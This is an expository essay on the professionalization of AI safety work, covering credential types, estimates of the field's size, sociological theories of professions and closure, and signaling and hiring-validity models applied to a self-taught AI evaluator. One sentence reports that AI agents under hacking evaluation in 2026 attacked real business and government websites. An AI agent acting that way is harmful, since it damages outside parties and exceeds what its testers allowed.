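# Professionalization of AI safety work: expertise, credentials and control of entry

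## What is a profession, and what is AI safety work?

AI safety work is paid work to find, measure or prevent serious harm from AI systems, or to oversee that work. It grew out of internet forums and a few small nonprofits. Today AI companies, universities, government institutes and audit organizations hire for it, and some of them ask for formal qualifications. Sociologists call this kind of change professionalization, the process by which an occupation acquires training, credentials, associations, codes of conduct and legal recognition. Medicine and law went through it in the nineteenth century. Whether AI safety should do the same depends largely on how outsiders can tell who is good at the work, and on who loses the chance to do it if outsiders misjudge.

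Take a self-taught evaluator, someone who tests what an AI system can do and how it behaves. She left university after a year and has since spent four years building tests of whether AI models can break into computer networks. Two companies changed their products because of what she found. A government institute is now advertising a post for this work, but it requires a master's degree in computer science.

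Anyone who meets the requirement has finished a long course and passed university exams in programming and probably some statistics. Because finishing takes years of effort, the degree may also be evidence of persistence and ability that an application form can't show, which economists call signaling. The rule also leaves the institute with fewer applications to read. But a degree is much weaker evidence that an applicant can write a test that a model fails for the right reasons. The rule also excludes our evaluator and everyone else who learned on the job or couldn't pay for the degree, whether or not they are competent. It seems worthwhile only if degrees predict performance fairly well in a kind of work that hardly existed as a job before 2023.

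### Professions and credentials

A profession is an occupation that claims specialized knowledge and has some recognized control over who does the work and how. Medicine is the standard example. Scholars disagree about whether the knowledge or the control matters more. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes nineteenth-century professionalization as a process of exclusion, in which associations, accreditation and ethics codes marked the boundaries of a body of knowledge and also restricted entry. The sociologist Andrew Abbott considers knowledge more important. In a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), he remarks that beauticians have licenses and real estate has an ethics code, so neither can distinguish a profession. He thinks abstract knowledge does, because it lets an occupation redefine its problems and take on new ones. According to a review of his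 book, *The system of professions*, Abbott counts an occupation as a profession if and only if it can abstract its knowledge in this way. By that standard, AI safety is a profession if it can do so, whether or not the law requires a license.

The terms for credentials are easier to define, although government usage complicates them. A credential is any recognized mark of training or competence, such as a first-aid certificate. Registration requires practitioners to put their names on an authority's list, usually without a test; the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) gives construction contractors as the common case. Certification is a body's statement that a person has met its standard, and people without it may still practice. The National Phlebotomy Association, for instance, certifies people who draw blood, but most US states don't require its certificate.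 Licensure is a legal rule that only those judged qualified may do the work, so an unlicensed person who fills a tooth breaks the law even if the filling is good.

Accreditation applies to organizations, schools and programs, not to people. For example, an agency reviews a nursing course and decides whether it is sound. Private agencies do most of the accrediting in the United States, and according to the Department of Education's *History and Context of Accreditation in the United States*, they have no legal control over the schools they judge.

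The names of credentials do not always match these definitions, however. A "certified nurse aide" must hold the certificate before working in a federally regulated nursing home, so, as the National Governors Association explains, the certificate is really a license. OPLR's *Occupational Regulation Framework* (2025), a working paper from the office that reviews occupational rules for the state of Utah, describes the opposite case, in which some rules called "licenses" are voluntary in practice. It also proposes a hybrid, "mandatory certification," which would be a light form of licensure under the definitions above. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics draws the line differently, reserving "certification" for credentials from non-governmental bodies, which leaves no obvious place for the voluntary certificates that some states issue.

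So it is safer to ignore a scheme's name and ask whether a person without the credential may lawfully do the work. Our evaluator may, because the institute's degree requirement is one employer's hiring rule, and she can test AI models for anyone else who will pay her. But if every large employer adopted the same rule, it would restrict her almost as much as a license requirement. Sociologists use the term occupational closure for any restriction of work and its rewards to people who meet a set condition, whether or not a statute imposes it.

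### The kinds of AI safety work

Technical research tries to understand AI models or to make them safer. Its topics have changed quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted safety papers by topic and year and found that the share on interpretability and understanding (roughly, what goes on inside a model) fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Over the same years, robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling rose from 18% to 60%, while agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The shares are unstable for any year with fewer than 50 papers, so the exact figures for the early years are uncertain, but noise probably doesn't explain a shift this large. Such changes make it hard to write a syllabus. A qualification based on the papers of 2020 would have devoted a good deal of time to agent foundations, which had nearly vanished from the literature by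 2025.

Our example is evaluation. An evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, records how often it succeeds, and judges whether the result reflects the model's ability or a flaw in the test. METR and Apollo Research specialize in this work. Mistakes in evaluation can cause harm directly. In 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

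Auditing overlaps with evaluation, and people often use the two words interchangeably. An AI auditor assesses a system, or the developer's controls over it, against a standard and on behalf of someone else. An evaluator might report that a model completed three hacking tasks out of ten. An auditor would also ask whether that result is acceptable under the standard, and whether the company ran the safeguards it said it ran. Jefferson Public Radio uses "evaluator" for both jobs, as do many of the lawmakers it covers.

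Policy work covers drafting rules, advising legislators, and researching how governments and companies might manage AI. Employers include think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and regulators such as the European AI Office.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) divides the field differently. Its survey form offers researchers four areas: technical, normative (philosophy and ethics), sociotechnical (psychology, social science, studies of fairness) and governance. The form puts evaluation under "technical" and has no heading for auditing. That may be because it was meant for researchers, but the omission does suggest that people in the field have not yet settled where auditing belongs.

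The employers are just as mixed. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) used a list of 35 labs to collect safety papers. The list includes companies such as Anthropic, Meta and Google Research, nonprofits such as Redwood Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A credential that all of them accept would have to satisfy both a philosophy-minded nonprofit and a civil service personnel office.

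### How many people do it

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a September forum post, is the best published count. It estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 in total (two half-time employees make one full-time equivalent). The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

The author looked for AI safety organizations with web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many staff at each worked on safety. The estimates add up to 645 full-time equivalents at 70 technical organizations, including 620 at organizations still active, and 489 full-time equivalents at 45 non-technical organizations.

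Commenters on the post soon found both undercounting and overcounting. One, who works on technical safety in academia, objected that the figure counts only people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations. It leaves out, for example, a professor's student who considers herself a language-model researcher but spends half her week on safety. The commenter expected this undercount to outweigh everything else, and thought Chinese research institutes in particular were worth searching. The post counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work belonged in the total. The post also contains at least one clear mistake, listing the nonprofit Apart Research twice in the technical table, once with 10 people and once with 40.

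Other estimates are vaguer and mostly higher. In January 2023 the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimated that around 400 people were working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, and that about 800 more were in complementary roles (*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on AI risk*). More recently, the organization's *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives a figure of "only a few thousand people" working on the most important challenges from AI. Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, is "pretty confident" that the number working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. He bases this on his knowledge of the organizations, and mentions newer commissioned estimates that remain unpublished.

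About 1,100 people appear to have worked at identifiable AI safety organizations in late 2025, and the total is probably a few thousand if it includes people who do the work without calling it AI safety. The AI industry is far larger. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counted about 519,000 people developing AI systems in the United States alone as of March 2026. Even 5,000 safety workers worldwide would be roughly one for every hundred of those developers.

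Credentials become more useful to employers as a field grows. In a field of 100 people, employers know most of the candidates or know someone who does, so a diploma adds little. On the way to several thousand people, employers start to get applicants whom neither they nor their contacts know.

### From forums to government institutes

The oldest organizations in the 2025 count are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, founded in 2005. Much of the early argument took place on public web forums, mainly LessWrong and later the Effective Altruism Forum. Anyone could post there, and a person's standing came from what they wrote. The field still uses the forums this way. The 2025 count was posted on both, and readers reviewed it informally in the comments.

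Company teams and university groups came next. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* dates DeepMind to 2010, OpenAI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI to 2016, and Anthropic to 2021, with groups at MIT, New York University and elsewhere starting around the same time as Anthropic. Growth was slow until about 2020 and then sped up. An exponential curve fitted to the technical data shows staff numbers growing 21% a year, which doubles the field about every three and a half years. Fellowships, short training programs that pair newcomers with experienced researchers, also date from this period, and completing one has since become something of a credential.

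Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023, and the European AI Office followed in 2024. The British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the 2025 count, the three bodies together had about 135 full-time equivalents, roughly one in eight of the whole field, and the British institute accounted for half of the 100 or so people in the table's "evals" category. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. According to the table, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ended its technical research the same year, and the other table lists it as an advocacy group. Within about two years, a visible part of the field's jobs had moved to government employers with pay grades and personnel rules.

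### Skill, formality and legal control

The word "professional" covers three distinct changes that tend to occur together. The people in an occupation can get better at the work. The occupation can become more formal, with fixed job titles, set courses, associations and written standards. And it can gain legal control, so that only legally recognized practitioners may do certain tasks.

Any of these can happen without the others. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes a data-entry firm in Barbados where managers expected "professionalism" from the women they employed, by which they meant dress and bearing. The work had this formality but very little else, and it paid less than farm and domestic work. Computing is nearly the reverse, since its workers are generally considered skilled but are rarely licensed. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of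 the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, only 6.4% of US workers in computer and mathematical occupations held a license, compared with 71.3% of healthcare practitioners and 59.8% of people in legal occupations. In the computing group, 86.7% had neither a license nor a certification.

AI safety workers have probably become more skilled, if only because more people have spent more years in the field, but this is hard to demonstrate because headcounts and paper counts don't measure skill. The field has clearly become more formal. It has institutes and fellowships, and in September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. A new group devoted to AI evaluation also held its launch in New York, with United Nations officials present.

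Legal control has barely begun. California's governor signed two laws that same month, one setting standards for the organizations that would employ evaluators and the other creating a registry of evaluators. The word "registry" doesn't indicate how strict the regulation is. As the National Governors Association points out, a registry is just a list and can accompany any level of regulation, from a simple sign-up to a full license. Jefferson Public Radio, in its account of the two laws, mentions no license that individuals need before testing a model.

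Our evaluator is therefore free to carry on, but to test a model before its release she needs the developer's permission. Evaluators generally work under contract to the companies whose systems they test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both laws, says evaluators have told her that they are careful about what they say so that the companies will work with them again. At present, who can evaluate the most advanced systems depends more on the developers' permission than on any degree or statute.

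## How does an occupation gain control over a kind of work?

An evaluator who needs a developer's permission to test its model has little control over her own work. Physicians have much more, because other physicians write their exams, hear complaints against them and decide what counts as proper treatment. Sociologists have tried since at least the 1930s to explain how an occupation gains this kind of control, and they disagree about whether the public benefits when it does.

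### Traits and sequences

Early scholars mostly answered this question by listing how medicine and law differed from ordinary jobs. Bellini and Maestripieri, in *Introduction. Within, between, beyond*, name a 1933 book by Carr-Saunders and Wilson as the pioneering work of this kind, and say the lists stressed specialist competence and altruism. Functionalist sociologists, who explained institutions by what they contribute to society, gave a reason why these traits should bring rewards. In their view, society badly needs good surgeons, so it offers high pay and prestige to attract talented people. Patients can't check a surgeon's work, but the surgeon's ethic of service protects them. If that is right, professions have control because they do something important and do it well.

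Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, put the traits in chronological order. He studied the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical path among the established professions. People begin doing the work full time, then found a training school, which eventually moves into a university. Next they form an association, which campaigns for a license. A formal code of ethics comes last. Newer occupations often took these steps out of order, which Wilensky attributed to struggles over power and status.

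AI safety fits Wilensky's sequence only loosely. It has had full-time workers for about two decades, but its training consists largely of short fellowships. A new evaluators' group and California's two laws then arrived in the same month. Wilensky wouldn't have taken any of this as proof that a profession was forming. He mainly concluded that very few occupations would ever reach the authority of medicine or law, and that calling every change "professionalization" hides newer forms of organization.

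Wilensky's account of what lets an occupation sustain its claim to a kind of work is more useful than the sequence. In Wilensky (1980), *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short look back at the article, he called this account the most original theme and was surprised that people rarely cited it. An occupation's knowledge has to be neither so general that laymen already have it nor so narrow that somebody can reduce it to a program. Advice on how to be a good friend is too general to support a profession, and taking a temperature is too narrow. People learn the knowledge between these extremes partly from books and partly by working under supervision, and some of it is hard to write down. A self-taught evaluator probably has more of the practical part than a new graduate.

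By the 1960s many sociologists suspected that the lists described professions as professions liked to describe themselves. Everett Hughes argued that it was misleading to treat professions as the only occupations with skill and ethics. In Wilensky's paraphrase, harsher critics such as C. Wright Mills thought that established professions showed "the venality and fakery of a used car dealer."

Codes of ethics show the difficulty of identifying professions by a list of traits. Until the Supreme Court intervened in 1977, American bar codes generally forbade lawyers to advertise. The ban may have protected clients from misleading claims, but it also stopped a young lawyer from advertising wills at half the usual price. Someone working from a list of traits would count the code as evidence of altruism.

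People in an occupation can also read the list of traits and set out to acquire them. Wilensky reports that he was astonished by how many leaders of professional associations read his article and asked him to help them achieve professional status (he declined). Because an occupation can acquire the traits on purpose, having them is weak evidence of the competence and public spirit they were supposed to indicate.

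### Closure: keeping other people out

Max Weber argued early in the twentieth century that when more and more people compete for a fixed number of good positions, those who already hold them have a reason to limit the competition. They pick a visible characteristic that many outsiders lack and make it a condition of entry. Religion, descent, language and exam certificates have all been used this way. The characteristic need not be relevant to the work. EBSCO's *Weber and Social Closure* contrasts this explanation with Marxism, which looks to class conflict, and with functionalism, which treats inequality as a stabilizing force. Weber thought the demand for diplomas in his day came from a desire for fewer rivals rather than a sudden thirst for education.

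Frank Parkin developed the idea in *Marxism and Class Theory* (1979). He called it exclusion when a group shuts out people below it, and usurpation when an excluded group tries to take a share of what those above it hold. One group can do both at once. For example, a nurses' association might demand the right to prescribe drugs, which is usurpation against doctors, and also want a rule against nursing aides giving injections, which is exclusion. Parkin also noticed that a credential protects the people who already have it, because they take the test once, usually when young, and then count as competent for the rest of their careers. That would be a serious defect in a field whose topics change as fast as AI safety's.

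Magali Sarfatti Larson's *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) describes how an occupation turns one scarce resource, special knowledge, into another, money and social standing. She calls this effort a "professional project," and its two goals are control of a market and higher status for the whole group. Buyers can't inspect a professional's service beforehand, as they could a sack of flour, so the occupation standardizes the sellers. It puts them all through similar schooling, so that the public learns to recognize a "doctor" as a single kind of practitioner, and then asks the state to keep everyone else out of the market. Larson considers the university at least as important as the license, because it makes the credential look like a reward for merit.

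If closure works, it should raise pay. Kim Weeden tested this across US occupations in a 2002 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, looking at five devices: licenses, educational credentials, voluntary certification, associations and unions. A device might raise pay by cutting the supply of workers, increasing demand for the service, steering customers toward members, or assuring customers of quality. Weeden found that licensed occupations paid more than expected given their workers' skills and schooling.

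Later studies disagree about the effects of licensing. Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner also find that license holders earn more and are more likely to be employed, after controlling for observable differences that include occupational status. But people who finish a licensing course may also be unusually determined, which the researchers couldn't control for. Work in Progress' *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages* (2017) reports no wage premium, and finds that licensing brought more people into occupations, particularly from traditionally disadvantaged groups. Weber would have predicted nearly the opposite. Part of the explanation may be that a license fixes how much training is enough. Without a license, according to the same article, workers keep competing by getting more education.

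Even a solid pay premium wouldn't settle whether a credential merely shields its holders from competition, though. One of Weeden's four routes to higher pay is a credential that identifies better workers, and customers would have good reason to pay more for them.

Eliot Freidson, whose 2001 book Bellini and Maestripieri summarize, defended closure. He saw professionalism as a third way of organizing work, besides the market and bureaucracy, and preferred it to both, but he thought it needed a closed market to guarantee good work. The reasoning is roughly that few people will spend eight years learning to do something properly if anyone with a weekend course can undercut them. So a sociologist can accept that professions exclude people and still think the exclusion is worth having, though whether it is depends on what the training teaches.

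### Abbott: the contest over tasks

Closure theory focuses on one occupation and the people it excludes, while Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) looks at several occupations that want the same work. His central term is jurisdiction, the recognized link between an occupation and the tasks it claims. Occupations compete for jurisdictions, and one group's gain is usually another's loss, so Abbott thinks nobody can properly write the history of one profession without covering the occupations it competes with.

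He starts with the work itself, which he divides into diagnosis, inference and treatment. In diagnosis, the professional gathers the relevant facts about a case and fits them to a category that the profession recognizes. A man comes to a doctor tired, thirsty and losing weight. The doctor treats his divorce as irrelevant, orders a blood test and classifies him as diabetic. Treatment goes from the category to an action, in this case perhaps insulin and a change of diet. Inference is the reasoning between the two, and it matters when the diagnosis doesn't make the treatment obvious. If the man also has failing kidneys and keeps forgetting his pills, the doctor has to work out what will happen under each possible plan.

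Problems at each step can attract rivals. Work that needs almost no inference becomes routine, and lower-paid workers can take it over. But if every case needs a great deal of inference, the profession appears to be guessing and has trouble showing that its methods work. Wilensky makes a similar point about knowledge that is too narrow or too vague.

An occupation can use abstract knowledge to win work by redescribing a problem so that it falls within the occupation's own competence, which Abbott calls reduction. For a long time heavy drinking was mainly a matter for ministers and magistrates, who treated it as a sin or an offense. Once doctors could describe it as a disease, with causes and a typical course, they had a claim to it that didn't depend on having treated drinkers before. Abstract knowledge also helps an occupation defend the work it has. When a rival offers better procedures,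 a group with a theory can argue that they are a special case of what it already does, which a group that knows only a list of procedures can't do.

Accountants and lawyers have lately had to defend themselves in this way against software. *How Professional Actions Connect and Protect* (Faulconbridge, Henriksen and Seabrooke, 2021) includes Faulconbridge's observations of firms in England that had adopted AI tools. The tools took over work trainees had done by hand, such as selecting samples for an audit or reviewing documents before a deal. The firms hired technologists to run them, and some of those technologists became partners. There was little resistance. Accountants and lawyers gave up much of the early analysis (part of diagnosis) but kept the work of interpreting results (inference) and advising on what to do (treatment). They now described the tasks they had given up as never having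 been the professional part of their work.

The Big Four accounting firms also used technology to expand their legal services, and some accountants began to advise on managing staff, which probably brought them into conflict with human resources consultants. Faulconbridge and colleagues cite evidence that clients can lose from such conflicts because the professions put their effort into guarding boundaries. These observations come from one country and date from 2021 or earlier, and the line between routine work and inference has very likely moved since.

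### Arenas and settlements

An occupation claims control over work in the workplace, in public opinion and in the law. In the workplace, boundaries are loose. A nurse alone on a night shift may do things that officially only a doctor does, having learned how by watching doctors. Abbott calls this workplace assimilation, and it means that the people doing a task are often not the ones with the title. In public opinion, claims are simpler and boundaries look sharper, because the public has a general idea of what doctors and nurses do but knows little about how they divide the work in practice. Legal claims, made in courts, legislatures and agencies, have to be precise and take a long time to win, but they last. The law often confirms a division of work that the public has already accepted.

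An occupation can therefore control a task in one arena but not in another. Evaluators' contracts with AI developers are part of the workplace arena, and a developer can decline to renew one next month. California's new laws are part of the legal arena, where reversing a decision requires another bill.

A contest seldom ends with one side taking full control of the work. Abbott describes several kinds of settlement. Some of the examples in this table illustrate his categories but don't come from his book.

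| Settlement | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | One occupation controls the task and may exclude all others | Surgeons and surgery |
| Subordination | One occupation directs, another works under it | Physicians and hospital nurses |
| Divided labor | Two occupations split the task as rough equals | Architects and structural engineers |
| Intellectual control | One occupation owns the theory, others practice widely | Psychiatrists and psychotherapy in the mid-twentieth century |
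| Advisory control | One occupation interprets or comments on work that another controls | A psychiatrist advising a court on a defendant's fitness for trial |
| Division by client | Different occupations do similar work for different people | Psychiatrists for the well-off, social workers for the poor |

Subordination is less stable than it looks, because subordinates learn to do the work themselves, for example on night shifts when there is less supervision. The group in charge has to keep justifying why people who can evidently do the task shouldn't do it unsupervised.

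### Who should treat unhappiness?

One of the three long case studies in Abbott's book concerns what Americans came to call personal problems, such as anxiety, low spirits and trouble at home. In the mid-nineteenth century, a person who wanted help with these would most likely have gone to a minister. The clergy had the clients and the public's trust, but they lacked a theory of these as problems in their own right. They tended to see despair as a spiritual condition and offered much the same consolation and exhortation to everyone, so their work involved hardly any diagnosis and little inference.

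Neurologists supplied both. In 1869 the American physician George Beard described "neurasthenia," an exhaustion of the nervous system that could explain fatigue, worry, headaches and sleeplessness. A nervous lawyer who had gone to his minister for advice could now go to a specialist and hear that he had a physical illness. Neurologists prescribed rest, special diets and mild electric currents. This reduction, of the kind doctors later applied to drinking, worked for several decades.

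Psychiatrists started from a worse position than neurologists. Most of them ran asylums, often far from the cities, and saw only people whom families or courts had committed. Around the turn of the twentieth century, they began moving into outpatient clinics, courts and schools. They argued that small failures of adjustment could grow into serious mental illness if untreated, so psychiatry should deal with everyday problems too. Psychoanalysis then gave them an elaborate method for tracing a complaint to a hidden cause and treating it. The neurologists' explanation, tired nerves, had never given the expert as much to do. By the 1930s psychiatrists had largely displaced the neurologists.

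The clergy tried to regain this work. In 1906 an Episcopal church in Boston started the Emmanuel Movement by opening a clinic where ministers offered psychotherapy with physicians' help. Doctors soon objected to amateurs practicing it. In the following decades many ministers trained in counseling at hospitals, where they learned psychiatric ideas and in effect accepted a junior role. Psychiatrists didn't keep the work to themselves for long either, since psychologists and social workers came to provide a large share of the therapy.

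### Two corrections

Abbott's account focuses on occupations, and the sociologist Gil Eyal thinks this leaves out most of what makes expertise work. In *For a Sociology of Expertise* (2013), he distinguishes experts, the people who claim a jurisdiction, from expertise, the whole arrangement of instruments, concepts, institutions and often laypeople that gets a task done.

Eyal's case is the rise in autism diagnoses in the United States. He traces much of it to the 1970s, when families stopped sending children with intellectual disabilities to large institutions. Children who had been in those institutions, or would have been, now lived at home, and parents, researchers and therapists developed new ways to assess and teach them. Parents carried out therapy, ran organizations and helped change how people understood autism. Child psychiatrists lost exclusive control over the condition, but the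 capacity to recognize and treat it grew. In Abbott's terms, the psychiatrists' loss of control looks like a defeat for their profession, though Eyal would add that expertise can become more powerful when experts share it.

The same point applies fairly directly to evaluation. A capable evaluator can't find out much without access to the model, computing power and a good set of test tasks, and a license wouldn't give her any of these.

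Bellini and Maestripieri report that Julia Evetts distinguishes two kinds of professionalism by who sets the standards. In occupational professionalism, colleagues regulate each other and clients trust them, while in organizational professionalism the employer regulates the work. Theek organizational kind involves managers, standard procedures, a hierarchy and outside measures of performance. The word "professional" applies to both, and an employer may use it to get staff to police themselves. A hospital that asks doctors to be professional may mean that they should use their judgment or that they should complete their paperwork on time.

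In 1964, Wilensky concluded from data on 490 professors, lawyers and engineers that bureaucracy may weaken the service ideal more than it threatens autonomy. A salaried expert might keep her freedom to choose methods but come to care mainly about what her employer cares about. He also found that an orientation toward clients undermines control by colleagues, which is a worry for evaluators whose clients are the companies they evaluate. But professionals can also use large firms to advance their own collective projects, according to a line of research that Bellini and Maestripieri describe. English accountants seem to have done this with their technologists.

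### Where the theories disagree

Beauticians are a good case for closure theory. Even if their licenses don't make them a profession by Abbott's standard, they have obtained legal control over their work, which many occupations that require more learning lack. Closure theory at least leads researchers to look at who gained from the licensing rule and who lobbied for it.

This explanation works much less well for neurologists and psychiatrists. Both groups were physicians with the same kind of medical license, so exclusion by license can't explain why one displaced the other. Abbott can explain it because he looks at what each group could do with a case.

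But the same story shows a weakness in Abbott's theory. Neurasthenia was the dominant diagnosis for decades, but American psychiatrists dropped it from their diagnostic manual in 1980. Much of the psychoanalytic theory that replaced it has fared little better. Each became accepted because it gave experts a persuasive way to classify complaints and something to do about them, whether or not patients recovered at a higher rate. An occupation needs abstract knowledge that looks effective to the people who award jurisdictions. Knowledge that is effective may be more likely to look that way, but Abbott gives no measure of competence that would let us check. Closure theory doesn't provide one either, and it can describe the exclusion of quacks and of able rivals in the same terms.

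Each theory can be applied to the institute's advertisement for an evaluator with a master's degree. A follower of Weber or Parkin would point out that people with degrees gain from the requirement, and would expect them to defend it once they made up most of the staff. Abbott would ask whether computer scientists were claiming the task from people with a background in, say, breaking into networks. Evetts seems to explain best how the rule came about, since the employer wrote it and evaluators as a group had no part in it. None of these theories can show whether the degree holder is better at the job. To learn that, the institute would have to give both candidates the same model to test and have someone compare their findings without knowing whose were whose.

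## Do credentials show competence or restrict entry?

Suppose the institute makes that comparison across 1,000 applicants for its evaluator posts, 200 of whom are competent. (The numbers are invented, and a real employer wouldn't know how many applicants were competent.) If 60% of the competent applicants and 20% of the rest hold the master's degree, requiring it lets through 120 competent people and 160 others, so 43% of those who get through can do the job. Random selection would give 20%, so the degree is some evidence of competence. But the requirement also excludes 80 people who could have done the work, including our evaluator.

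Defenders of the requirement will cite the 43% and critics will cite the 80, and neither side is wrong, since both figures come from the same rule. Nearly any credential that some competent people lack will give some evidence of competence and also restrict entry, so it is more useful to compare the requirement with another way of choosing people.

One alternative is a work-sample test, which gives each applicant a small piece of the actual job. The institute might ask applicants to design a test for a model and explain what a failure on it would mean. Suppose 80% of the competent applicants pass and 10% of the others do. The institute would then admit 160 competent people and 80 others, so 67% of those admitted would be competent, and it would reject 40 competent people instead of 80.

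| Rule | Admitted | Competent among them | Competent people shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 0 |
| Degree | 280 | 120 (43%) | 80 |
| Work sample | 240 | 160 (67%) | 40 |
| Both | 112 | 96 (86%) | 104 |

The last row assumes that competent applicants are equally likely to pass the test with or without a degree, and that the same is true of incompetent applicants. Requiring both a degree and a passed test gives the institute the best group of finalists, but it excludes more than half of the competent applicants. Employers often require both anyway to save time. Marking 1,000 work samples at an hour each would take one person about half a year, while checking a degree takes a few minutes.

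Turning away competent applicants who lack a degree matters more when the law requires the degree than when a single institute does. If the institute has 50 posts, it can fill them from the 120 competent degree holders, and the 80 competent applicants without degrees can apply elsewhere. If a law requires the degree for anyone doing the work, those 80 people leave the field.

### How a degree can inform without teaching anything

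A degree may predict performance because the course taught people how to do the work. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that a degree could predict performance perfectly even if the course taught them nothing.

In Spence's model, an employer can't observe how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring. Each applicant in Group I is worth 1 to the employer, and each applicant in Group II is worth 2. Anyone can acquire any level of education y, but it costs a Group I applicant y and a Group II applicant y/2, perhaps because Group II applicants find exams easier. The cost includes time and tedium as well as fees.

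Suppose the employer believes that everyone with education of at least some level y\* is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Nobody will stop partway to y\*, because that costs something and earns nothing, and nobody will go beyond it. Each applicant therefore has two options:

- A member of Group I earns 1 without education and 2 − y\* with it, so she stays out if 1 > 2 − y\*, which means y\* > 1.
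- A member of Group II earns 1 without education and 2 − y\*/2 with it, so she enrolls if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, which means y\* < 2.

If y\* is between 1 and 2, the two groups separate. At 1.5, for example, a member of Group I would be left with 0.5 after studying, so she doesn't study and takes 1 instead. A member of Group II would be left with 1.25, so she studies. The employer hires people, watches them work and finds that the belief was correct, even though education has made nobody more productive.

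Any requirement within that range sorts people equally well, but one of 1.9 wastes more of Group II's time than one of 1.1. So an occupation that raises its entry requirement from a bachelor's degree to a master's may not sort people any better.

Competent people can lose from a signal that identifies them perfectly. If Group II were one applicant in five, as in the institute's case, and there were no degrees, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.2. With a degree requirement of 1.2, a competent person keeps 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, which is more than she would get without degrees. With a requirement of 1.8, she keeps only 1.1, which is less. Members of Group I lose in both cases, since their pay falls from 1.2 to 1.

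Spence also describes a diploma requirement that conveys no information. The employer believes that people without a diploma are worth 1 and that people with one are a mixture, worth 1.2 on average. If the diploma costs Group I less than 0.2, everyone gets one. The requirement can then last indefinitely, because nobody applies without a diploma and so nothing contradicts the employer's belief.

Education sorts people usefully only if it costs less for more productive people. Spence calls this a critical assumption, and it fails when the cost depends on money or family circumstances. Our evaluator may be worth 2 to an employer, but each unit of education may also cost her 2 because she would have to borrow for the fees and give up her income. At a requirement of 1.5 units, she would pay 3 to gain 1, so she doesn't get the degree and the employer treats her as a member of Group I. If the employer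 never hires anyone without the degree, it will never learn of the mistake. Spence notes that an employer's beliefs can drive a group out of a market in this way, which also removes the data that would have corrected those beliefs.

Groups can also face different requirements for no good reason. In one of Spence's examples, men and women have the same abilities and costs, but employers expect 1.1 units of education from a productive man and 1.9 from a productive woman. Both beliefs prove correct, so neither changes. An outside observer might conclude that women needed more education to become as productive as men.

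Under the model, even if degree holders turn out to be better evaluators, the institute can't tell whether the course improved them. That matters if someone proposes to put everybody through the course. The model doesn't show that real degrees teach nothing, and a master's in computer science presumably teaches a fair amount of programming.

### How well do hiring methods predict performance?

Psychologists have measured how well various hiring methods predict job performance, usually as rated by supervisors. They report a correlation, which is 0 if the method is no better than chance and 1 if it ranks people perfectly. The standard figures used to come from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which gave 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for tests of general mental ability, but only 0.10 for years of education.

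*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, a 2022 paper by Paul Sackett and three coauthors, argued that many of these figures were too high. An employer sees the performance only of the people it hired, who tend to have scored well, and this hides part of the relationship between scores and performance. Reviewers therefore adjust the correlations upward. Sackett and his coauthors thought many of these adjustments were far too large, particularly for studies of existing employees, where the problem is usually small. Their revised averages were 0.42 for structured interviews (the same questions for everyone, with set scoring), 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for work samples, 0.31 for mental ability, 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.07 for years of experience.

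By this standard, the evaluator's four years in the job are by themselves weak evidence of her competence. The institute should judge her competence by the tests she built.

The figures also show that the invented example was too generous. If performance and test scores both follow a bell curve, a work sample with a correlation of 0.33 that admitted the top 240 applicants would find about 80 of the 200 competent ones, not 160. A rule that admitted 280 people on a characteristic with a correlation of 0.10 would find about 66, compared with 56 by chance. The work sample still does better than years of education, but two-thirds of the people it admits are not competent. A degree in the right subject may well predict performance better than years of education in general, and all of these correlations are averages over many jobs, few of which resemble testing AI models. Still, an employer who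 relies on any one of these methods will make many mistakes.

### The case for a minimum standard

The institute can at least test its applicants, while a household that needs an electrician usually can't. In his 1970 article on the market for "lemons," or bad used cars, George Akerlof explained how buyers' ignorance can ruin a market. Suppose half of all electricians are careful and half are careless. An hour of careful work is worth $100 to a household, and careful electricians won't work for less than $80. An hour of careless work is worth $40, and careless electricians will accept $30. Households can't tell them apart, so they offer the average value, $70, and the careful electricians find other work. Once households realize that only careless electricians are left, they offer $40. They can no longer buy careful work, even though an hour of it is worth $20 more to them than careful electricians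 would accept. Akerlof listed the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers among the institutions that reduce this uncertainty.

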